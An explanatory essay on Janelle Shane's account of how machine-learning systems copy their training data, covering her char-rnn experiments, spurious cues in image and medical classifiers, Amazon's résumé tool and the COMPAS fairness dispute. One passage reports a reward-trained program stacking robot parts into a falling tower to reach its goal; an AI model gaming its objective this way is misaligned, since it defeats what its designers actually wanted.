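# Janelle Shane on biased training data and the real-world harms of narrow AI

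## Janelle Shane and her account of how machines learn from examples

Janelle Shane is an optics researcher in Colorado who writes about the mistakes artificial intelligence makes. She runs the blog AI Weirdness, and in November 2019 she published a popular book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*. She gave a TED talk on the same subject that year. She argues that machine-learning systems copy whatever patterns their examples contain, including human prejudice, and that their danger comes from how limited they are. Most of her evidence comes from small experiments on her own laptop.

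### Career and works

AI is a sideline for Shane, who earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of California, San Diego, and then joined Boulder Nonlinear Systems, which builds custom equipment for controlling light. Her projects there include ultrafast microscopy and steering beams without moving parts for planetary landers and self-driving cars, according to SPIE's *Photonics Unfettered*. "I'm not a neural network researcher," she said in UC San Diego's *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017), and she said of her blog, "My goal is humor."

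Shane's interest in AI goes back to a talk she heard just after high school. As she recalled in Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil*, the speaker studied evolutionary algorithms, which improve a design by varying it and keeping what works. She remembers stories such as one about a program that designed a very good lens system in which one lens was 50 feet thick. Years later she came across computer-generated recipes that called for shredded bourbon, and began training her own networks. She has blogged about the results since 2016. Her book's title is a pickup line from one of those experiments. Her editor chose it, and she had doubts at first.

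### Rules and examples

People use "AI" to mean film robots, commercial software and services in which hidden staff do the work. Shane told Gizmodo that she uses the term as software developers do, to mean machine learning, in which the programmer supplies a goal and the computer works out how to reach it by trial and error. In a traditional program, a person writes out every step. Her definition excludes science fiction and services run by hidden staff. Such services were common enough in 2019 that her book cites a study that found no AI in 40 per cent of Europe's AI start-ups.

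The book illustrates the difference with two programs that write knock-knock jokes. Yu (2024) describes the example in detail in *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a book notice for the Michigan Law Review. In the rule-based approach, a programmer writes out the structure that all such jokes share, with slots for a name and a punchline, and then enters lists of names and punchlines. The computer fills the slots, so every joke has the right form and contains only what the programmer put there.

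For the machine-learning version the programmer writes no skeleton and hands over a file of existing jokes, the training data. To the computer this file is a string of numbers, one for each character, with no labels on the words, the names or the punchlines. Training then repeats a short cycle. The model produces a guess, the training program compares the guess with the real jokes, and it adjusts the model so that the next guess comes closer. (A person wrote the instructions for adjusting, as Yu points out, so there is an ordinary rule-based program inside the machine-learning one.)

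Shane's usual tool is char-rnn, a small neural network, which is a web of simple units that each take in numbers, do a calculation and pass a number on. It predicts the next character in a text. If the training text so far reads "chocolat", the network assigns every character in its data a probability of coming next, and the text shows that the right answer is "e". The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to "e", so it is about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1 and about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5. It doesn't depend on whether a joke is funny or a word is rude. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this many times through the whole file. To generate new text, the computer draws a character according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the line and draws again.

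The early output in the book is mostly the letter "k", with spaces and line breaks, presumably because those are the most common characters in a file of knock-knock jokes. After more rounds of training, the program gets the layout right but still confuses the words, so the visitor at the door is "Bool" in one line and "Hane" in the next. It then produces some working jokes, many of them partly copied from the training data. Finally it produces a new joke that makes sense, though it took Shane to recognize that it was any good. The visitor is Alec, and the punchline is "Alec- Knock Knock jokes."

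In CNN's *This quirky experiment highlights AI's biggest challenges* (2018), Shane said that the network answers the question "What did the humans in my data set do?" rather than determining the best answer.

### What the training data leaves out

Shane first got wide attention for an experiment with paint names, which she described in *New paint colors invented by neural network*, a May 2017 post on AI Weirdness. She gave a network about 7,700 Sherwin-Williams paint names, each with its red, green and blue values. She checked progress at a low "creativity" setting, which keeps the output close to the network's most probable guesses. At the first checkpoint, the colour values were valid but the names were garbled attempts at brown, blue and gray. By the second, "green" and "gray" were spelled correctly but attached to the wrong colours. The finished network got some basic colours right some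 of the time, and otherwise produced names such as "Turdly".

Looking back on this in her TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, Shane said she had thought she was asking for attractive paint names, but she had actually asked for letter combinations like those on the list. She said of the AI, "So its entire world is the data that I gave it."

A network's output can go beyond its training data. For *Generated ice cream flavors* (AI Weirdness, 2018), Shane trained a network on a list of 1,600 flavours collected by coding classes at a middle school in Austin, Texas. It produced "Candied Nose", although "nose" appeared nowhere on the list. The list contained the letters needed to spell the word, but no information about noses or what people will put in a dessert. "The data" also includes anything used in earlier training. Developers often save time by retraining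 an existing network on a new task, which is called transfer learning. Physics World (2020) traces the flavour "Necrostar with Chocolate Person" to a network first trained on the names of heavy-metal bands.

Quantity matters as well. When Shane trains a model on just eight ice-cream flavours in the book, it gives the same eight back. With so few names, most strings of letters have only one possible continuation, so copying is the surest way to a low penalty. "In other words, this algorithm has failed to generalize," she writes. None of the eight contains an "f", which means the model could never have produced "fudge" or "toffee". More than 2,000 flavours gave her new ones, among them "carrot beer" and "milky ginger chocolate peppercorn". (Both names also appear in the 2018 blog post, where the list had 1,600 entries. The book's examples are probably best read as illustrations and not as a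 laboratory record, though the contrast with eight flavours survives either way.)

Shane trained a network on BuzzFeed headlines, hoping for new ones in English, and got lines like "29 choses qui aphole donnar desdade". About half the headlines in the collection turned out to be in other languages. Nothing in the file distinguished the languages or indicated that she wanted English, so the network learned a blend, and more data would not have helped. The problem went away when Shane removed the foreign headlines.

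Her Halloween costumes were harder to fix. In AI Weirdness' *Halloween costumes by tiny neural net* (2025), she asked a network trained on data from 2017 to complete the phrase "Kpop D", hoping for the recent film *KPop Demon Hunters*, and got "Kpop Donald science". Readers sent in newer costumes, which brought the list to 8,362 entries in AI Weirdness' *Tiny neural net Halloween costumes are the best* (2025), but the network still failed, producing "Kpop dumpster". Most readers had entered the film's characters by name, and the one who gave the title had spelled it "K-Pop", which char-rnn treats as a different string, unrelated to "Kpop". A single contributor had also skewed the dataset by submitting more than 60 variations on Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice. These made up only about one in a hundred of the distinct entries, but the output was full of costumes like "Holy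 Bear Ginsburg".

Shane holds that the same limit applies to large language models such as ChatGPT, which companies train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In her view, an event or perspective missing from the training data is also missing from the resulting model. A chatbot with web search can look up a missing event, but a missing perspective is harder to notice because the user would have to know to ask for it.

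### The five principles and the six-legged cat

Shane sums this up in five principles of AI weirdness, which appear in an extract from her book in Outlook Business. She thinks AI is dangerous because it is "not smart enough", rather than because it is too clever, and she puts its brainpower at roughly that of a worm. It has no real grasp of the problem people want solved. It still tries to follow their instructions to the letter, and it takes the path of least resistance in doing so.

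The paint names already show the gap between what a programmer asks for and what she wants. Shane's favourite example of the easy path comes from trial-and-error learning, where training raises a score, set by a reward function, instead of lowering a penalty. Researchers give a program some robot parts and reward it for getting from A to B. The program tends to stack the parts into a tower, which falls over and lands on B.

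Shane's comparison of AI to a worm and her phrase "not smart enough" are claims about how capable AI was in 2019 and where its harms come from. No number of ice cream examples could settle them. Whether they still hold depends on systems far larger than char-rnn.

A passage just before the principles connects the comedy to something serious. Shane argues that an AI that draws a cat or writes a joke makes "the same sorts of mistakes" as one that sorts medical images, "except it's glaringly obvious" when the cat has six legs. A wrong reading of a scan or a wrong score on a résumé looks exactly like a right one. This is why she hunts for errors. They are "what I look for", she told The Believer, because they show her what a program has and hasn't picked up.

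There is good reason to believe her because the training is so similar. A medical classifier also goes through rounds of guessing, comparison and adjustment, and if it is penalized only for wrong labels, it can rely on anything in the picture that tends to appear with the right one. Researchers found a fish classifier that relied on the fingers of the anglers holding the fish, and Amazon abandoned a résumé tool that had learned to mark women down. Still, similar training is only a reason to suspect a particular hospital's software, and someone has to test that software to find out whether it has the same problem.

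Her demonstrations are strong evidence about what causes a model's odd results. She can read all of her training data, so she can trace an odd result to the entries that produced it. Even better, she can change the data and rerun the experiment, as she did with the headlines (which worked) and the costumes (which didn't). Outsiders can seldom do this with a commercial system because companies tend to keep their data secret.

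Shane selects her examples, which is a sensible way to get good jokes but makes them no guide to how often working systems fail. In the passage from the book in Science Friday's *Human Art By Artificial Intelligence*, she puts the share of generated text worth showing at "a tenth or a hundredth", and says she always selects it to tell a story or make a point. Twenty absurd flavours may therefore have been chosen from two thousand. She also selects the model. She explains on AI Weirdness (2026) that, for a set of drawing prompts in autumn 2026, she gave up on the newer language model Gemma 3 because its suggestions were dull, and went back to char-rnn and a list of 42,000 racehorse names.

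A bad costume idea doesn't hurt anybody. CNN wrote in 2018 that skewed data matters little in Shane's hobby but could matter a great deal when software helps decide who gets a mortgage or a job. Researchers need records of real decisions about people to learn who loses out and by how much.

### Reception

Reviewers mostly treated the book as an explanation of AI and liked it as one. Physics World's reviewer called it a "deft, informative and often screamingly funny primer" and recommended it to physicists, many of whom were then taking up machine learning. Chemistry World's reviewer found the argument "highly compelling" and felt much better informed after reading it.

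Yu's praise carries more weight because Yu applies Shane's account of training to another book, *Noise* (2021), in which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend algorithms as a remedy for inconsistent human judgement. Yu objects that a model trained on inconsistent or prejudiced judgements may learn those faults and then apply them with perfect consistency. Shane's popular book explains training well enough to support that objection.

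In The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence still has a long way to go*, from April 2020, the reviewer noted that Shane keeps mainly to the lighter side of her subject, and was reassured by her seemingly convincing case that AI would not take jobs in the near future, though garbled recipes are weak evidence for that. Eden (2024), in *Book Review*, made the sharpest criticism. He thought the book "somewhat dated" because it appeared just before large language models took off, and found that its many lists of daft output began to feel like padding. He also judged that its fundamentals "remain sound", and Shane would presumably agree. In Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, an interview from the ChatGPT years, she said she had been willing to write a book about such a fast-moving field because the kinds of mistakes these systems make had not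 changed since the beginning.

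## Image and medical systems that learned the wrong cue

In her TED talk (transcribed on Amara), Shane says that researchers trained an AI to identify a fish called a tench in pictures, then found that it was looking at the fingers of the anglers holding the fish. She told the story again in a July 2020 post on AI Weirdness, where she said the researchers were at the University of Tübingen in Germany. She was almost certainly referring to a result reported in Brendel and Bethge (2019), *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*.

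### How fingers came to mean fish

Brendel and Bethge wanted an image classifier whose decisions a person could check. Most networks mix information from all over a picture, which makes it hard to say what settled the answer. Theirs, called BagNet, works on small overlapping squares, at most 33 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. It gives every square a score for every category, then averages the scores over the whole picture:

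score for tench = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Here *s*₁ is the tench score of the first square and *n* is the number of squares. Since the total is a plain average, anyone can see exactly how much each square added to it.

They trained BagNet on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. Even with such small squares, BagNet had the right category among its five best guesses 87.6 per cent of the time. They then ran it on pictures from outside the training set and picked out the highest-scoring squares for each category. For tench, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up like a trophy in photographs. The fingers are a spurious cue, meaning that they appear with the right answer in the training data but are not what makes it right.

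Shane leaves out that BagNet can't use the shape of a whole fish, because Brendel and Bethge designed it to use only the details in small squares of a picture. They also tested whether ordinary networks depend on the same details. When they covered the parts of each picture that BagNet scored highest, the average confidence of ResNet-50, a standard network, in its top answer fell to between 0.26 and 0.29. Covering the parts chosen by the best of four other inspection methods lowered it only to 0.38. That test averaged over many categories, though, and they report no trial on pictures of tench without hands in them. Other networks probably use the fingers too, but it's unknown how many tench they would miss in a pond.

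In the 2020 post, Shane added evidence from BigGAN, an image generator trained on the same photographs. When she asked for a tench, it generated men holding something green and speckled, with no clear head or tail and many pink fingers. For "microphone", it generated stage lighting and human shapes, often with no microphone.

### Sheep and giraffes

Shane's sheep examples are closer to an experiment, because she kept the animal and changed its surroundings. In AI Weirdness' *Do neural nets dream of electric* (2018), she gave Microsoft Azure's image-labelling service photographs of green hillsides, and it tagged sheep where she found none even after zooming in. She then collected pictures of real sheep in unusual places and labelled most of them with another program, NeuralTalk2. Sheep indoors were labelled as cats, and sheep in someone's arms as dogs. Orange sheep were labelled as flowers,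 and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes.

Shane concluded that the system had come to associate the word "sheep" with a combination of fur-like texture and green landscape. Her explanation of the error fits the pattern well, but it is only a good guess, because she doesn't report how often the labels were right, the pictures differed in more than their backgrounds, and she couldn't look through Microsoft's training data as she could her own lists.

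On July 31, 2023, a giraffe was born without spots at a zoo in Tennessee. It was probably the first since 1972, so image models had almost nothing like it to learn from on the internet. For the AI Weirdness post *AI vs a giraffe with no spots*, Shane tried photographs of it on MMICL and InstructBLIP, two models that could answer questions about images, which she picked because they had online demos. MMICL never mentioned the missing spots. InstructBLIP described a pink umbrella that wasn't there, and once called the brown coat rare, but not on later tries. It answered "striped" when asked whether the giraffe was "striped, spotted, or plain", and "spotted" when Shane put that option first.

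She later told Scientific American that image-labelling programs described a spotted coat because a spotted coat was what they expected. Her own results don't quite support this. She had also tried an ordinary spotted baby giraffe, and InstructBLIP gave the same range of answers, including "striped". So its answers seem to have had little to do with the coat of either animal, which is a more basic failure than expecting spots. (She also said in that interview that the algorithm is "not really looking at the spots", and that part holds up.)

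Shane called the test "entirely unscientific" and offered three explanations: the photographs were too new for the models to have memorized them, the models give the most likely answer even when the correct one is unusual, and she was looking for the models' worst results while their makers show the best. Both models are long out of date.

### Who is to blame for the pictures

After discussing the tench, the 2020 post turns to the people who assemble training data. ImageNet's makers gathered its pictures automatically from the internet and relied on crowdsourced workers to filter them. The workers missed a lot, including offensive labels and pictures of people who didn't appear to have agreed to their use. The week of the post, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had pointed out offensive labels and other major problems in another collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. MIT's computer science laboratory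 permanently withdrew it instead of checking all 80 million images by hand.

Shane wrote that this was "not just a problem with bad data". She blamed a system that let major research groups release such collections, and a field with too little diversity to notice what was wrong. Most of the people in her generated images were white, and she asked whether her readers had noticed. She quoted the ethicist Shannon Vallor, who regards "we didn't know" as a confession rather than an excuse when it comes from an institution doing machine learning.

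The argument is strong for slurs and missing consent, which a careful institution could have found by looking, but I think it is weaker for the fingers.

A curator checking the tench category would have found correctly labelled pictures of tench, and could have noticed a problem only by asking what else the pictures had in common.

### The Stanford ruler

In a similar medical example, Shane told Gizmodo that researchers at Stanford trained a model to recognize skin cancer and discovered it was "looking for rulers instead of tumors", because many training pictures had rulers for scale. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* retells the story just as strongly. The introduction to Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), a radio interview with Shane, goes further, saying in the programme's words rather than hers that the model learned that tumours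 "always have a ruler next to them".

*Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page letter to a dermatology journal, is the usual source for the ruler claim. Later writers cite it for a remark that the model seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. The letter's abstract mentions no ruler experiment, and none of these writers gives a figure. The Stanford effect is therefore best treated as an informal observation rather than a measured result. On that evidence, Shane's wording goes too far, because a ruler can make a model somewhat more likely to predict malignancy even if the model relies mainly on the lesion.

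For a model to learn that a ruler means cancer, rulers have to be more common beside cancers than beside harmless moles. Suppose a data set has 500 malignant pictures, 400 of them with a ruler, and 500 benign ones, 50 with a ruler. A model that called a picture malignant only when it contained a ruler would be right about 400 of the malignant pictures and 450 of the benign ones, or 85 per cent of the total, without using any information about the skin.

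Now move the rule to a clinic that photographs half of each kind with a ruler. With the same numbers of patients, it gets 250 right in each group, or 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. It also misses 250 cancers where it used to miss 100. With equal numbers of malignant and benign pictures, the general formula is

accuracy = ½ + (*m* − *b*) / 2

where *m* is the share of malignant pictures with a ruler and *b* is the share of benign ones.

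Developers normally test a model on pictures they held back from training, but that doesn't catch this problem. Suppose they hold back 100 malignant and 100 benign pictures at random. About 80 of the malignant pictures and 10 of the benign ones will have rulers, so the rule scores 85 per cent again. The test shows that the model hasn't just memorized its training pictures, but it can't show that the rule depends on one clinic's habits, because the test pictures come from the same clinic.

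Real imbalances can be much smaller. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a count, which it calls very rough, for a public collection of skin images: 13 per cent of the cancerous pictures and 5 per cent of the benign ones contained some sort of measure. By the formula, a rule that looked only for rulers would be right 54 per cent of the time in a balanced set. The networks in that study still learned to use the rulers, but such a weak cue could only have changed some of their decisions.

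### Changing only the ruler, or only the ink

Researchers can measure such an effect by keeping the lesion the same and changing only the suspected cue. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) did this in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* with Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial product for recognizing melanoma. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles. Without a scale bar, the software flagged 87.0 per cent of the melanomas and correctly passed 87.9 per cent of the moles. Four of the six scale bars cut that second figure to between 43.9 per cent and zero, where zero means the software called every harmless mole a melanoma.

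This is much better evidence than the Stanford anecdote, and it concerns a product on the market. But two of the six designs made no significant difference to the network's results for the moles, so "ruler" may be too broad a name for what it had learned.

The same group had already tested the effect of surgical ink. Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with a violet pen before removing it, so ink may be more common in pictures of melanomas. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports results for 130 lesions, again 23 melanomas and 107 moles, photographed with and without ink. The researchers also cropped the marked pictures to cut the ink out.

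| Pictures | Melanomas flagged | Harmless moles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% |

The number of moles falsely flagged as melanoma rose from 17 to 58 with the ink and fell to 3 after cropping. The ink clearly raised the scores. The researchers suggest that an excess of inked melanomas in the training pictures may have caused this.

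### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

A cue can also be spread across the whole image, so that it can't be cropped out. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2 per cent in the Mount Sinai X-rays and about 1 per cent in the other two sets, so the source of an X-ray was a strong predictor of whether it showed pneumonia.

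A model's AUC is the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Even the 0.931 overstated how well the model detected pneumonia. It scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, while ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital, without looking at the images, scored 0.861.

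Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. When 5 per cent of the X-rays from each source showed pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those sources and nearly the same, 0.732, on X-rays from Indiana. When the shares were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, so that the hospital strongly predicted the disease, the model's score on new X-rays from those sources rose to 0.899, but its score in Indiana fell to 0.641.

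A separate network could identify the source of an X-ray from NIH or Mount Sinai more than 99.9 per cent of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image alone were enough to identify it. The Indiana results rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, and models trained at a single source did about as well on Indiana's X-rays as on those from their own source. Models did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of the five comparisons, so the problem is common but not universal.

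### Newer models and attempted corrections

Researchers are still finding these cues. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a way to search a network for internal units that respond to a named concept. In a melanoma model, the search found units for scale bars, blue plasters and red skin. The scale-bar unit counted slightly more towards "melanoma", while the other two counted strongly towards "other". However, the model was a VGG network, an old design.

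*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) extends the search to general-purpose models that handle both text and images. One experiment updates the ink test by adding four purple dots at random to synthetic pictures of light and dark skin and measuring how much this changes the log-probability the model gives to "malignant".

In an absurd example of the problem, models in one study "predicted" beer drinking from knee X-rays, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. One of the researchers resisted calling this cheating, saying the model "learned a way to solve the task given to it".

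Cropping worked well against ink because the researchers knew what to remove. Corrections during training are also limited to cues that people have identified. *Interpretations are useful* describes a training penalty for relying on regions that people had marked as irrelevant, in this case coloured patches in some of the benign skin pictures. Rulers weren't marked, and the corrected network learned to use them just as the uncorrected one did.

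Nobody has a complete list of the wrong cues that skin-lesion classifiers can learn, and *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) shows how much such a list may miss. Researchers blanked out the inside of each lesion, then its border, and finally removed information about its size, yet a network still classified the pictures much better than chance. *CAMEO* (September 2026) proposes editing the skin around a lesion without changing the lesion. It targets skin tone as well as rulers in the photographs, because a model can treat light surrounding skin as evidence for a condition that doctors have photographed more often on light-skinned patients. It also warns that these faults don't show up in balanced tests on familiar data, so a correction needs testing on other skin tones, devices and clinics.

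### From a wrong score to a harmed patient

None of these experiments followed patients. The closest they come to showing harm is Winkler and colleagues' finding that a product on sale could give badly wrong answers about real lesions. A patient would be harmed only if a clinic photographed moles with one of the scale bars that misled the software and a doctor trusted the software over their own examination. The harm would probably be needless worry and surgery, since neither the ink nor the scale bars made the software miss significantly more melanomas.

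In other cases, a model could miss disease. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model might learn to detect the tube instead. In an emergency department, it could then miss the condition in patients who haven't been treated yet. They offer this as a warning and don't report any case of it happening. They want trials at several working hospitals to measure how a model changes doctors' diagnoses.

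Shane's own view of medical AI is fairly moderate. When the host of Science Friday brought up software that outperforms doctors at spotting melanoma, she agreed that there was "a lot of promise" and suggested using AI as a second check on the images.

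## Hiring tools and risk scores that copied past human decisions

Doctors can check a skin-cancer model against biopsies, but employers have no comparable test for job applicants. They usually have a record of whom their recruiters picked, and a model trained on that record learns to predict their choices. In a passage of her book quoted in *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, Shane writes that such systems are "just learning to predict human behavior", not to identify the best decision.

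An employer may still present the prediction as impartial advice. Shane calls this "bias laundering" or "mathwashing", because the computer makes a prejudiced decision look like arithmetic. LibreTexts' *Don’t trust AI- it’s biased* reproduces a *Star Wars* meme she posted in June 2021, in which Anakin says "We're using AI instead of biased humans" and Padmé asks him, twice, what he trained it on. The laundering metaphor is older than her book. In October 2018 the ACLU, the American civil-liberties group, wrote that hiring tools were "laundering" human bias through software. It was writing about an Amazon project that became one of Shane's regular examples.

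### Amazon's résumé tool

The story comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team at Amazon built programs to review résumés. Some of the five people said the programs rated candidates from one to five stars, as shoppers rate products. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

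Amazon trained the models on ten years of résumés it had received, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

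Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those particular terms, but they could still discriminate in other ways. By the start of 2017 it had disbanded the team, partly because of the sexism and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results.

It isn't clear how much Amazon used the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. The two accounts are consistent only if looking at the recommendations doesn't count as using the tool to evaluate candidates.

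In her TED talk, transcribed on Amara, Shane says Amazon trained the model on the résumés of people it had hired. Dastin instead says Amazon used submitted résumés, which would include those of people it turned down, and doesn't say what the models were trained to predict. This matters for Shane's argument because models that learned from hiring decisions may have copied recruiters who passed over women. But if the models learned only what past applicants' résumés looked like, "women's" could have counted against a résumé because few applicants had written it, even if every recruiter had been fair.

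In a 2020 Penumbric interview, *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, Shane said Amazon had "released kind of a case study" of a tool it "ended up not rolling out". The disclosure came from anonymous sources, not Amazon. Her statement that the tool wasn't rolled out is close to Amazon's own account, but it leaves out that recruiters saw its rankings.

The case is good evidence that a model can infer an applicant's sex from ordinary words, and that even a company with many engineers may be unable to stop it. It is much weaker evidence of harm, since Dastin identifies no woman who lost a job because of the tool and gives no figure for how much it lowered anyone's score.

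### Why deleting sex is not enough

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 800 men and 200 equally able women have applied to a company. Its recruiters hired 40 per cent of the men, or 320, and 20 per cent of the women, or 40. The word "women's" appears on 60 of the women's résumés and on no others, and recruiters hired those 60 women at the same rate as the rest, so 12 got jobs. The company now deletes sex from its records and trains a model to predict who was hired. The model finds these hiring rates:

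with "women's": 12 / 60 = 20 per cent

without it: (360 − 12) / (1,000 − 60) = 348 / 940 = 37 per cent

The model is given no data on applicants' sex, but it gives a lower score to a résumé with that word. If the company interviews everyone who scores above the overall hiring rate of 36 per cent, it interviews all 940 applicants without the word and rejects all 60 women with it, however good they are.

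Deleting sex raises the average woman's score from 20 per cent to about 32, because the other 140 women now score the same as the men. But a real résumé contains hundreds of words, and each one that men and women use at different rates gives the model a little more information about sex. If the words together identify sex almost perfectly, the average scores return to nearly 40 per cent for men and 20 for women. Neutralizing only "women's", as Amazon did with its list of terms, leaves the other clues in place.

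A proxy is information given to a program that reveals other information withheld from it. In Penumbric, Shane uses the example of ZIP codes, which can reveal race, to answer companies that advertise their software as unbiased because it wasn't given data on race. The ACLU adds membership of a Black student union, languages spoken and, in video interviews, patterns of speech and eye contact. Yu makes a similar point against *Noise*, which says it should be possible in principle to design an algorithm that takes no account of race or gender. The race and gender columns are easy to remove, but removing all their proxies too could take out most of the résumé.

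A proxy can also be harder to detect than the ruler in the skin-cancer pictures, because the word "women's" predicts recruiters' decisions as long as they prefer men. A model that uses the word would therefore score better when tested on past decisions.

An employer could train a hiring tool on job performance instead. This is better, but an opinion piece in UnHerd points out that the people who turned out to be good at their jobs had to be hired first. The company has no performance records for the women it rejected.

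### COMPAS and the two meanings of accuracy

Shane's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. US courts and probation officers have used it to help make decisions such as whom to release before trial. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Shane cites this as a case of software repeating the bias in its data. The maker replied that the score was equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Shane objects that it was accurate about who gets arrested, which isn't the same as who commits a crime.

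ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. COMPAS runs from 1 to 10, and they counted everyone who scored 5 or more as higher risk. For most of the analysis, reoffending meant a new arrest within two years. The main comparison covered 7,214 people, and these are the results for Black and white defendants:

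| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasized the errors in COMPAS's ratings, finding that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, emphasized that a higher-risk rating was correct about as often for Black defendants as for white defendants.

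Both sides count the same people but divide by different totals. The 805 Black defendants mistakenly rated higher risk are 45 per cent of all the Black defendants who weren't rearrested, but only 37 per cent of those rated higher risk. Among white defendants rated higher risk, 41 per cent weren't rearrested. ProPublica itself confused the two groups in its answer to Northpointe, where it wrote that 45 per cent of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified. That figure applies to Black defendants who weren't rearrested. The same answer quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

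Northpointe called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. The algebra supports a good deal of this. Let *p* be the share of a group that is rearrested, *t* the share of those people whom the score rates higher risk, and *v* the share of higher-risk ratings that turn out to be right. In a group of *N* people, the score makes *tpN* correct higher-risk ratings. These are a fraction *v* of all such ratings, so there must be *tpN*(1 − *v*)/*v* mistaken ones. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who weren't rearrested gives the false-positive rate:

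*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If two groups have the same *t* and *v* but different rearrest rates, *f* has to differ, unless the score never gives a mistaken higher-risk rating or never gives a higher-risk rating to anyone who is rearrested. A score is calibrated when a given rating means the same chance of rearrest in every group, which requires the same *v*. So when rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score can't be calibrated and also have the same rates of both kinds of error across groups.

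If *t* = 0.63 and *v* = 0.61 for everyone, which are close to COMPAS's overall figures, the formula and Broward County's rearrest rates give false-positive rates of 43 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white ones. By this rough estimate, the difference in rearrest rates explains most of the gap ProPublica found. The county could close the gap by using a different cut-off for each race, but then the same rating would mean a different risk depending on the defendant's race.

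ProPublica also found that, among defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later rearrest record, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. This is suggestive, but the comparison left out some information that COMPAS uses, such as whether a person's friends have been in trouble.

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica's article, concluded that the article relied on faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) also says the findings "were not validated", although it opposes secret commercial scores. Still, anyone can recompute the error rates from the published counts, but those calculations can't settle the harder question of whether unequal error rates amount to bias.

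### What COMPAS learned from

COMPAS only partly fits Shane's account of machines that copy human decisions. Northpointe's manual, *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), describes a weighted sum. For the risk of violence it is

score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × problems with work and education + *w*₅ × history of breaking supervision rules

Northpointe weighted each item by how strongly it correlated with new offences in its study data. The weights therefore came from examples, as Shane's argument requires, but those examples showed what happened to offenders afterwards. COMPAS didn't learn from judges' decisions and doesn't predict them, so in this respect it differs from a model trained to imitate recruiters.

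The formula doesn't include race either, but it weighs age heavily. The manual describes a 51-year-old man with five earlier arrests for violence or weapons, the first at 33, who scores only 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and his first arrest had come at 16, he would score 8. Age at first arrest depends partly on where the police patrol, so it could act as a proxy for race, though the formula alone doesn't show that it does.

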